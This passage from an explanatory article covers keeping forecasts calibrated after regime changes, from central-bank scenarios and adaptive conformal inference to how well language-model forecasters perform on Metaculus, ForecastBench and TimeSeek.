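Alan Taylor, a committee member, argues that removing the chart does not remove the uncertainty: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". Scenarios depart from a baseline, so forecasters need one to construct them, and readers need to know how likely each departure is. Taylor suggests publishing guidance on the probabilities.

The three scenarios also varied the size of the energy shock together with how strongly wages and other prices respond to it. Taylor filled in the missing combinations, making nine in all. The paths depended mostly on energy prices in the first year, and the response of wages and other prices made a substantial difference only in the second and third. Forecasters would therefore learn little from a year of inflation data about which assumed response was right, and they should not narrow their longer-range forecasts just because the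 first year went as expected.

By November the Bank had returned to a central forecast, alongside one scenario for higher inflation and one for weaker demand. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) put September inflation at 3.5%, 0.4 points above its July projection, and expected inflation of about 5% by the middle of 2027, well above the peak in April's scenario A. Nobody can tell whether this counts against the Bank's forecasting, because it had never said how likely scenario A was. The overview of the November report describes the evidence that would lead to higher or lower interest rates, but it gives no probabilities for the two new scenarios either.

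Giving each scenario a probability would answer most of these objections. If each one also has a spread, the scenarios form a mixture like Dhar's, which has a mean and can be scored by anyone. Each probability should apply to a range of similar outcomes, because the chance that events follow any exact path is close to zero. Scenarios with probabilities work well when there are a few distinct possibilities, such as a war ending or escalating. A single band is simpler and probably better when many small causes could push the outcome in either direction.

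### Checking that forecasts are still useful

Forecasters who widen their forecasts need to check that they still tell people something. For yes/no questions, they can compare themselves with someone who always quotes the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / base rate's Brier score)

In the earlier rain example, the informed forecaster scored 0.09 and the base rate scored 0.21, for a skill of 57%. If that forecaster became nervous and said 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10% when nothing had changed, skill would fall to 38%. Saying 50% every day would give a skill of −19%, which is worse than using the base rate. The comparison should use a base rate that was available when the forecasts were made. The rate over the test period is a tougher standard because nobody knew it in advance.

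Over a reasonably long record, forecasters can tell whether their intervals are too narrow or too wide by checking what share of their average interval score comes from misses. If errors are normally distributed and a 90% interval has the right width, misses account for about 20% of the score, however large the errors are. If the true spread is twice what the forecaster assumed, that share rises to 74%. If the interval is twice as wide as it should be, the share is close to zero.

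Finally, forecasters should decide in advance when they will narrow their forecasts again. Kate Barker was on the Bank's committee during the 2008 financial crisis. In Aikman and Barwell's collection, she recalls that the committee widened the fan charts and that afterwards "it never seemed appropriate to say we were less uncertain". She adds that very wide charts can make less informed readers think the Bank doesn't know what it is doing.

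Narrowing is hard partly because evidence for it builds up slowly. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on whether the standard deviation of errors is 1 or 2. An error of 3 multiplies the odds of the larger spread by almost 15. An error of zero is the strongest evidence a single outcome can give for the smaller spread, but it only doubles the odds. On average, it takes about three outcomes to reach odds of 9 to 1 on the correct spread if that spread is 2, and about seven if it is 1.

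A simple way to decide when to return to the old interval width is to keep recording whether each outcome would have fallen inside the old 90% interval. Each hit, meaning an outcome inside that interval, multiplies the odds that the old spread applies rather than one twice as wide by about 1.5, and each miss divides them by about 4. Starting from even odds, six hits in a row give odds of almost 13 to 1, which is a reasonable point to return to the old width. Adaptive conformal inference does something similar automatically.

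This works for forecasts that resolve every month or quarter. Someone who makes one forecast a year would have to wait six years, so they should also set a date by which they will reduce the extra width unless new evidence justifies keeping it.

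## How trained models lose calibration, and how to correct them as outcomes arrive

A trained model uses a function fitted to past data to turn inputs into probabilities. That function stays the same after a regime change, so the model can keep assigning probabilities of 99% while its hit rate falls. Someone has to refit the model or add a rule that adjusts its forecasts as outcomes arrive. Such rules work well when outcomes are plentiful and prompt, but much less well otherwise.

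### Confident on unfamiliar images

Image classifiers are a convenient test case because researchers can control how much the test images differ from the training images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on two standard image collections, then tested them on copies distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They measured the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy.

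One of the methods they tested was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number T, chosen on held-out data from before the shift. For a choice between two labels, this is the log-odds scaling described earlier, with λ = 1/T. It kept the gap small on mildly distorted images. The gap grew significantly as the distortion increased, but temperature scaling was still better than no correction.

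Ensembles, which average the probabilities from networks trained separately from different random starting points, performed best under large shifts. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit, while a single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original. Ensembles probably help because separately trained networks give similar answers on familiar images and different answers on strange ones. If three networks give 99% to "cat" and two give 99% to "dog", the average for "cat" is only about 60%, even though each network still gives 99% to its own answer. Averaging doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake.

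A method chosen on results from before a shift can also be the wrong one afterward. On handwritten digits, the method with the worst accuracy on ordinary test images had the best Brier score by a wide margin once the images were heavily rotated or moved sideways. Ovadia and colleagues also showed the digit classifiers pictures of letters, for which no answer could be right, and most methods still gave confident answers.

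### Why an old correction stops working

Temperature scaling is a recalibration map. If s is the model's stated probability and x is everything the model knows about a case, the correct map is

g(s) = average of p(y = 1 | x) over all cases to which the model gives s

As in the earlier bank examples, this average changes when individual risks or the mix of cases changes, but the fitted map stays the same.

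Suppose that when a classifier assigns 99% confidence to its answers, it is right on 96% of clear images and 76% of blurred ones. If 5% of these images were blurred when the developers fitted the map, the overall hit rate was 95%, so the map turns 99% into 95%, which corresponds to a T of about 1.6. The table shows what happens as blurred images become more common.

| Share of blurred images | True hit rate at a stated 99% | Map's output | T needed |
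|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 86% | 95% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 76% | 95% | 4.0 |

Only the mix of clear and blurred images has changed. The developers can refit T once they have new outcomes. About 50 outcomes would be enough to estimate a hit rate of 86% with a standard error of five percentage points. But the refitted map will fail too if the mix changes again. If the developers can guess in advance that blur will matter, a better solution is to give the map a measure of blur as a second input.

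Developers also need to check calibration separately from how well the model ranks cases, because a change can make every probability wrong while the ranking stays accurate.

### Time-series foundation models

Some newer forecasting models are well calibrated from the start. Time-series foundation models are trained on data from many fields and can forecast a new series without being refitted to it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them against two older methods on six datasets, including online reviews, blood glucose, crime and patents. It compared the share of outcomes that should have fallen below each of nine predicted quantiles, from 10% to 90%, with the share that did. The average difference for the foundation models was close to or below five percentage points on every dataset except patents. The older methods did worse and were consistently underconfident.

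Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because the foundation models' training directly rewards accurate quantiles, whereas image and text models are trained on other goals. However, every model was overconfident on the patent data. The foundation models were also overconfident in long forecasts that used their own predictions as inputs.

The simplest version of this procedure makes a model overconfident by treating its central forecasts as if they had happened. Suppose a series moves each period by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and a model can forecast only 16 periods at a time. Once the model adds its first 16 forecasts to the data, its 80% interval for period 17 is ±1.28, as narrow as the one for period 1. But the true standard deviation after 17 periods is √17, or 4.1, so the interval covers only 24% of outcomes. Carrying several possible paths forward reduces the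 problem. Models that can forecast the whole span in one pass tended to be better calibrated.

The study did not test what happens after a distribution shift, so good calibration on these datasets is weak evidence about a regime-change year. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) did study shifts, in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*. They leave the trained forecaster unchanged and add a small correction to its forecasts, which the system updates once each forecast's outcome is known. A penalty discourages large departures from what the system learned before the shift, and a gate can switch the correction off, restoring the original forecast. They report better stability and accuracy under both covariate and concept shift for several types of forecaster, including some based on language models. The option to fall back on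 the original forecast seems sensible, because a correction learned from a few new outcomes will often be mostly noise.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a simpler approach that puts an interval around any model's forecasts, using only the size of its past errors. To make a 90% interval from 99 past errors:

1. Take 99 cases that the model did not train on, and record how far each outcome was from the forecast.
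2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest. In general, with n errors and a target miss rate of α, take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Extend the next forecast by that distance on both sides.

The method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. It has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the interval contains the outcome. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the model is poor, though a poor model's intervals will be wide.

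After a regime change, new errors are no longer exchangeable with old ones. In the earlier example of a doubled spread, coverage falls to 59%. One remedy is a rolling window that drops the oldest error whenever a new one arrives, but it restores coverage slowly. With a window of 100 errors, coverage is only about 68% after 20 outcomes from the new regime, and 81% after 50.

### Adaptive conformal inference

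Adaptive conformal inference speeds this up by also changing which error it picks from the sorted list. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a setting αₜ that changes after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower setting produces a wider interval. With a target α of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. The setting therefore stays level on average when there are nine hits for every miss, which matches the target miss rate.

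The table shows the rule applied to three misses in a row. Its values are for normally distributed past errors with a standard deviation of 1, and leave out the new errors.

| Forecast | Setting | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.64 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±1.92 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | ±2.58 | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Infinite | Hit |
| 5 to 10 | −0.030 rising to −0.005 | Infinite | Hits |
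| 11 | 0.000 | Infinite | Hit |
| 12 | 0.005 | ±2.81 | – |

At a setting of 0.010, the rule gives an interval that would have covered 99% of past errors. At −0.035, the interval would have to cover 103.5%, which is impossible, so the rule gives one that includes every possible value. That interval can't miss, so the setting rises by 0.005 after each outcome, and the forecaster has no useful interval for eight outcomes.

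A strong reaction is justified here. The chance of missing all three intervals would be 1 in 18,000 if nothing had changed, but about 1 in 36 if the spread had doubled. After a doubling, though, the correct interval is ±3.29, which corresponds to a setting of 0.001. The rule's steps are too coarse to reach that setting, so it jumps from an infinite interval to one that is too narrow.

In practice, a forecaster would cap the interval width, but this creates another problem if the setting can keep falling. Suppose the level of a series jumps so far that 20 capped intervals miss in a row. The setting falls to −0.80, and after the forecaster fixes the central forecast, it takes 160 hits to bring the setting back to zero. A forecaster who caps the width should therefore also stop the setting from falling below zero.

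A smaller step, such as the 0.005 Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, avoids most of this but adapts more slowly. The table compares the two steps, again without adding new errors to the list. The recovery times are based on the setting's average path, without random variation.

| Step size | Misses in a row that make the interval infinite | Outcomes needed to bring coverage from 59% back to 85% after the spread doubles |
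|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | About 100 |
| 0.05 | 3 | About 10 |

With the smaller step, Gibbs and Candès made 90% intervals for the daily volatility of 12 shares, using a model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. Ordinary conformal intervals failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals kept Fannie Mae's coverage, measured over two-year periods, about as close to 90% as chance allows, and they performed well on the other 11 shares. The method suits daily data because even a recovery that needs 100 outcomes takes less than five months.

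### What the guarantee promises

Adaptive conformal inference comes with a guarantee that holds however the data behave, even if an adversary chooses them. After T outcomes, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting setting. With a start of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, this allows a difference of 0.95/5 = 0.19 after 100 outcomes, and 0.019 after 1,000.

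The proof is short. Adding up all the updates and rearranging gives

share of misses − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (Tγ), with t = T

The setting always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. A negative setting produces an infinite interval, so the next outcome must be a hit, and a setting above 1 produces an empty interval, so the next outcome must be a miss. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as T grows.

This equation also gives a tighter limit on excess misses than the published bound. The bound's figure of 0.19 comes from the case where the setting rises from 0.10 to 1.05, which would mean too few misses. Too many misses would lower the setting, which can fall only from 0.10 to −0.05. The excess is therefore at most 0.15/5 = 0.03, so no more than 13% of the first 100 intervals can miss. With a step of 0.005, the same calculation allows up to 31%.

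The guarantee requires no assumptions about the world, but its usefulness is limited because it concerns only the average over time. Anyone can get exactly 90% coverage by repeatedly issuing nine infinite intervals and then an empty one. The guarantee also permits a run of misses during a crisis followed by a long period of intervals that are too wide, which serves forecast users poorly if they need the forecasts most during the crisis. This is another reason to compare methods on the interval score.

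### Tuning the step

The best step size depends on how quickly the world is changing, which the forecaster doesn't know. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) reports simulations in which errors were independent and nothing changed. Raising the step from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened the average interval score by about 7%, from 4.15 to 4.43. Using a large step as a precaution therefore does fairly little harm in quiet times, although the largest step also brought coverage below 89%.

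Several newer methods avoid a fixed step:

- **Fully adaptive conformal inference (FACI)** runs several copies of the rule with different steps. It averages their settings, giving more weight to copies that have recently done well.
- **Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP)** runs copies that start at different times and last for different periods. This is meant to give good results over every stretch of time, as well as over the whole record.
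- **Conformal PID control** borrows from the controllers that engineers use in thermostats. It adjusts the width directly, using the latest result, the total of past results and the change since the previous one.

All three still wait for misses before they widen.

### Recomputing old errors

Adaptive methods can also leave intervals too wide after the model has recovered. Suppose the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, and a model that refits every day takes 50 days to learn the new one. Its large errors from those 50 days stay in the list used to set its intervals. By day 60 the model is accurate again, but the old errors still widen its intervals.

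*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) solves this by recomputing every error in the list whenever a new outcome arrives. For each past case, the method calculates how far off the current model would have been if trained on all the recent data except that case. In one simulation, the effects of ten inputs changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 observations. In another, a nonlinear relationship changed at the same point. The table compares this method with the usual one. Both use the same type of regression and adaptive rule.

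| 90% intervals | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| First simulation, usual method | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| First simulation, errors recomputed | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| Second simulation, usual method | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Second simulation, errors recomputed | 90.3% | 2.13 |

Recomputing the errors narrowed the intervals by 30% in the first simulation and 19% in the second, and brought coverage closer to the target. The method also recovered faster on electricity prices and on the share price of the insurer AIG, which collapsed in 2008.

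Refitting a model once for every past case is usually far too slow. Jun and Ohn use a shortcut that works for regressions in which each prediction is a weighted sum of past outcomes. They also use only the latest 250 observations, and found that this choice matters a great deal.

Human forecasters who change their method after a bad year should also test the new method on past cases, rather than judge its uncertainty only by the old method's errors. The recomputed errors will probably be too small, though, because people remember the outcomes and can't leave a case out as a statistical model can.

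### When outcomes arrive late

A forecaster issues many more forecasts before the outcome of a year-ahead forecast arrives, and all of them may be wrong for the same reason. El Halabi and Brandt show that if outcomes arrive τ periods late, the adaptive rule splits into τ separate, interleaved sequences. With monthly forecasts made a year ahead, January's result affects only the interval for the following January, and the same holds for the other months.

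Each sequence receives one outcome in every τ, so the bound on the coverage error becomes τ times as large. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, with the same settings as before, the bound is 0.19 after 1,200 outcomes, which take 100 years to collect.

That is a worst case. For a more practical picture, El Halabi and Brandt ran simulations in which either the mean or the spread of the errors changed abruptly. They measured how long coverage over the latest 100 outcomes stayed below 89%, for a target of 90%.

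| Change in the errors | Delay of 1 | Delay of 5 | Delay of 20 | Delay of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up by 1 standard deviation | 99 | 151 | 192 | 178 |
| Mean up by 4 standard deviations | 102 | 131 | 119 | 114 |
| Spread doubled | 136 | 162 | 195 | 223 |
| Spread multiplied by 8 | 132 | 165 | 155 | 143 |

Longer delays generally made coverage fall further after a change, but did not always make it recover more slowly. The recovery times are weak evidence of how quickly the intervals themselves improved, because a burst of misses stays in a 100-outcome average for 100 outcomes. The researchers also chose the best step for each delay after seeing the results, which a forecaster can't do.

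These simulations used signed errors, which record direction as well as size. The method sets each end of the interval separately, so it can recentre an interval as well as widen it. When the mean moved, the intervals widened sharply and then narrowed around the new level as the list filled with new errors, but they stayed wide when the spread grew. An interval built from the size of errors alone would have stayed wide in both cases, which is another reason to record the direction of each error.

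Whether late feedback is worth reacting to depends on how long errors stay similar. Suppose each error equals φ times the previous one plus noise. The correlation between errors k periods apart is φᵏ, and it falls to 37% after

L = −1 / ln φ

periods. El Halabi and Brandt call L the memory. If φ is 0.95, L is about 20 periods. When the delay was much shorter than the memory, large steps worked best and intervals could be better than if errors had been independent. Once the delay reached the memory, the best step was usually close to the smallest one available.

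For errors of this kind, the ratio of delay to memory explained performance much better than the delay alone. The ratio explained performance less well when the errors switched between regimes at random, which is arguably closer to the problem in a regime-change year. It is still plausible that a forecaster should react strongly to last year's miss only if its cause is likely to affect the next outcome too.

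### A test on 48 economic series

*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) provides the best comparison of these methods on economic data. It covers 48 series: inflation in the euro area and the 27 EU countries, 13 US economic and energy series, and seven daily financial series. Every method put 90% intervals around the same point forecasts.

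Oancea also proposed a method for regime changes. It weights each past error by how recent it is, how closely conditions then resemble conditions now, and how likely both periods are to belong to the same regime. It then applies an adaptive rule on top. In the table, a rank of 1 is best out of seven, and the coverage figures are for forecasts one step ahead.

| Method | Average rank on interval score, 1 step ahead | Average rank, 12 steps ahead | Average coverage | Series with coverage below 80% |
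|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAOCP | 2.19 | 4.50 | 86.8% | 5 |
| FACI | 2.73 | 3.33 | 88.3% | 0 |
| Regime-aware method | 3.10 | 4.92 | 89.0% | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 4.38 | 4.56 | 88.4% | 1 |
| Conformal PID control | 4.52 | 4.75 | 82.5% | 20 |
| Ordinary, rolling window | 5.52 | 3.05 | 84.1% | 16 |
| Ordinary, fixed errors | 5.56 | 2.89 | 78.1% | 22 |

One step ahead, the regime-aware method came third on the interval score. Oancea had first designed it for the inflation series, but SAOCP beat it on nearly all of those and on 39 of the 48 series overall. The regime-aware method's coverage was the closest to 90%, but it needed some of the widest intervals to achieve this.

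Removing the part that deals with regimes made the interval score only 0.7% worse, while removing the adaptive rule made it 11.8% worse. In Oancea's seven simulations, one of which combined several kinds of shift, the regime-aware method had the worst average rank, probably because it must estimate more quantities from the same data, which adds noise. However, it widened its intervals sooner than FACI during the 2021–23 surge in German and Romanian inflation. A forecaster who cares mainly about coverage in the first months of a change might consider this worth the extra width.

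The choice among the top three depends on what the intervals are for. The differences in their ranks are small enough to be due to chance. SAOCP had the best scores, but its coverage was below 85% on 20 series. A statistical office that publishes "90% intervals" would find that hard to defend, while an investor who cares about the total penalty for width and misses might not mind. FACI looks like a good default, since it came second on the score and its coverage never fell below 80%.

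For forecasts twelve steps ahead, the ranking nearly reversed. The two ordinary methods, which never adjust their settings, had better interval scores than all the adaptive ones. Feedback arrived so late that reacting to it did more harm than good, which fits the results on delay and memory. The three leading methods fell well short of 90% coverage: the regime-aware method reached 84%, FACI 82% and SAOCP 79%. On one series, the regime-aware method gave infinite intervals for up to 17% of its long-range forecasts. Oancea left these out of the average scores, so the method's true result is worse than the table shows.

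The test provides limited evidence about regime changes, for two reasons. Of the 48 series, 28 measure European inflation and went through the same surge, so the series are far from independent. The point forecasts also came from a model that Oancea trained once and never updated. In practice a forecaster would refit the model as well, and after a lasting shift in the average, refitting would probably help more than any change to the intervals.

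### After a product release

Adaptive intervals look better when outcomes arrive every hour. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) forecasts quality scores for 50 AI agents. The scores combine benchmark results with measures of popularity, public opinion and developer activity, and a new release can change them abruptly. After a release of the coding tool Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over 48 hours. Ordinary conformal intervals kept the same width, and their coverage fell. In calm periods, the adaptive intervals were only 8% wider than the ordinary ones.

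The 35% figure comes from a single release, so the response to other releases could differ a lot. Releases are also unusual among regime changes because companies often announce them. An adaptive rule reacts only after the first few misses, but a forecaster who knows the release date could avoid those misses by widening the intervals beforehand.

The same study shows that intervals can meet their coverage target on average but fall well short for some agents. The target was 80%, and Gao and colleagues report that coverage averaged 80.4% across all agents but only 64.6% across the 15 on which different sources disagreed most. Calibrating these 15 separately raised their coverage to 80.4% and made their intervals 22% wider. The size of the problem is uncertain, because the paper gives the number of agents with coverage below 75% as five in one place and 11 in another. An adaptive rule that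 pools all its outcomes can likewise meet its target on average while missing it for some groups. Running a separate rule for each group solves this, but each rule then learns from fewer outcomes.

This drawback is small with hourly data and large for most human forecasters. Someone who resolves 20 interval forecasts a year and uses a step of 0.05 is guaranteed only that at most 25% of the first year's intervals will miss, when the target is 10%. If they split the forecasts into four subjects with a separate rule for each, the limit for each subject after one year is 70%. With so few outcomes, the forecaster's assumptions about what has changed matter more than the choice of adaptive rule.

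## How well language-model forecasters stay calibrated

A language-model forecaster can answer far more questions than a person, so a shortage of outcomes is less of a problem. Its weakness after a regime change is that the underlying model was trained on text that ends at its knowledge cutoff. The best systems now match skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions, but there is much less evidence about how well they forecast when the world no longer resembles their training data.

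### How the systems work

The forecasting website Metaculus runs 65 simple bots that differ mainly in which language model they use. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a typical bot searches the internet for news, adds the results to a prompt of about 30 lines, runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers. The prompt includes today's date and the exact conditions for a "yes". It also contains instructions to describe the status quo and one scenario for each answer, and to give the status quo extra weight because the world usually changes slowly.

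Stronger systems add more steps. Cassi, one of the most accurate, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for each, filters the results for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Many builders also adjust their system's final probability with a recalibration map or a cap on extreme values.

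### How accurate they are

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros. It selects the bots on questions that the Pros don't answer and hides the Pros' forecasts from them. On a yes/no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so a negative score means the Pros did better. The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

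| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, in proportional terms, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% lower. Neither of the 2026 results is distinguishable from zero. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

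Individual Pros still have an edge. They took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking in spring and six in summer. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters,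 with Cassi ranked highest. The comparison is less direct than Metaculus's because the superforecasters answered different questions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty.

### Whether the scores reflect market prices

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the prompt can include the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A model could score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasting, but the objection is serious.

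*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much seeing the market price improves a forecaster's score. On ForecastBench's index, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

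The comparison with the market puts the language models at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the prompts gave an older price. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. Even so, three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the older price would have.

Cassi and the superforecasters both saw the market prices, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. Both scored about five points above what copying the prices would have earned, and their leads over the market look larger than chance if each is tested alone. ForecastBench also generates questions from data series. These questions have no market, so copying prices can't explain the results on them. By July, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard for those questions.

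*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) withheld all market prices from the models. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score only about 7% worse than the market's. The objection is therefore strong against the typical ForecastBench entry but much weaker against the best systems.

If a system mostly repeats market prices, its forecasts will reflect a regime change only once traders respond to it. The system will also repeat the market's calibration errors, such as pricing political events too close to 50%.

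### Good averages in ordinary years

Tournament results come mostly from questions unaffected by a regime change, so they can favour a forecaster who would do worse in a regime-change year. Suppose one bot assigns a 90% probability to every event and a more cautious one assigns 80%. The events happen 90% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 30% of the time on questions affected by a regime change. The table gives the bots' average Brier scores.

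| Share of questions affected | Confident bot | Cautious bot |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 30% | 0.234 | 0.208 |

The confident bot wins the ordinary tournament and loses in the regime-change year. Nothing in the first result warns its users about the second.

In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved no. Telling a model to favour the status quo probably helps in such a season, but it is bad advice just after the status quo has ended. Some questions covered unusual events, such as Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, but Metaculus did not score these separately. Matching the Pros offers little reassurance, since skilled people also miss regime changes.

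### Past the knowledge cutoff

A model's training data give it base rates, such as how often governments fall or how long a rise in inflation lasts. These go out of date if the regime changes after the training cutoff. For example, a model whose data ended in December 2020 would have learned a recent history of mostly low, stable inflation. If it were forecasting inflation in mid-2021, a search would show that prices were rising at an annual rate of 5% or more, but it would still have to estimate how long that would last, which professional economists got wrong.

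A model also can't determine whether its data are a week old or two years old unless the prompt supplies the date. Even with the date, its forecast has to allow for the chance that a regime has ended since the cutoff, and that chance grows every month. Builders also report the opposite confusion about dates, in which a bot treats an open question as already settled and submits a near-certain forecast.

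*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, cites a decline in language models' performance on the Daily Oracle benchmark over four years, by 21.5% on true/false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. If the decline was steady, performance on the true/false questions fell roughly 5% a year. The benchmark uses past events, so models may have known some of the answers to the older questions, which would exaggerate the decline. To limit the effect of ageing, ForecastBench excludes models more than a year past their cutoff from its difficulty estimates.

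These figures measure accuracy, which can fall without hurting calibration if a model becomes less confident as its knowledge ages. Some evidence suggests that misplaced confidence is a larger problem than missing knowledge. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tested whether models could recall historical facts close to the subject of each question, and found that confidently wrong recall explained disagreement with market prices better than missing recall did. A builder could therefore ask a model for a few recent facts before it forecasts and correct any that are wrong.

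### What search repairs

Web search makes language models' forecasts much better on average. In TimeSeek, Lee and colleagues gave ten models 150 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved after the models' stated cutoffs. The models forecast each question at five points between its opening and closing, with and without web search, making 15,000 forecasts in all. The study measured skill by comparing each model's Brier score with the market's instead of the base rate's, so a positive number means the model beat the market. Search improved every model's overall skill, by between 0.14 and 0.59. The average gain was only 0.06 just after a question opened but 1.18 just before it closed, when recent news often makes the answer nearly certain.

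The gains from search also varied by subject. Search raised average skill by 0.96 on macroeconomic questions and 0.39 on sports questions, two subjects where a single published figure or result can be very informative. On political questions, it made seven of the ten models worse. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on those questions without search, with a skill of −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with search.

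*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) likewise found that adding news helped in some domains and hurt in others. The failures it describes include giving too much weight to rumours and to the most recent reports. Search engines return what journalists wrote about, so the results include many articles about a possible crisis and few about the months in which nothing happened. Search is good for finding the latest value of something, but it doesn't automatically give a model a new base rate. To get one, the system has to look up a series of past cases and count how often the event happened.

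### Whether models revise enough

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) compared how language models and human forecasters revise their forecasts. They collected 203 yes/no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. They treated new comments on a question as a sign that news had arrived, and for each comment they found the most closely related article from the week before. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs. Each model forecast once without the article and once with it, and the researchers compared the change with that in the human crowd's forecast.

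The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates were often inconsistent or too small. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to nearly 49%. It could often tell which way the evidence pointed but did not adjust its probability suitably.

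Giving the models every earlier news item as well as the latest one did not help. The two larger models then agreed with the crowd less often and more often reported a change when the crowd's forecast had not changed. Showing the models the crowd's forecast made no measurable difference.

There are reasons to doubt the finding that updates are too small. The models stated their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a move of three or four percentage points. They also saw only an article's headline, while human forecasters could read the whole article. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The smallest model tended to overreact and the larger ones tended to leave their forecasts unchanged, so the results may not extend to the systems that now compete with the Pros.

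Tests of larger models suggest something similar, though less directly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that several leading models were more accurate than markets long before an event, but that markets overtook them as the event approached and news arrived. TimeSeek shows the same pattern in more detail. The table gives the models' skill relative to the market when they had search.

| Share of the question's life elapsed | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
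|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Average of ten models | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.49 | −0.67 | −1.11 |

The models' forecasts may have improved despite the fall. If the market's Brier score improved from 0.20 at the start to 0.03 at the end, Claude's would have improved from 0.17 to 0.055, much less than the market's. Part of the market's late advantage probably comes from information that a web search can't find, so slow updating is only one possible explanation.

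Claude's disagreement with the market was informative only when the price was near 50%. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points, Claude was closer to the truth in 81% of cases with a price between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of cases with a price below 10% or above 90%. These cases include repeated forecasts on the same questions, so the percentages are rough.

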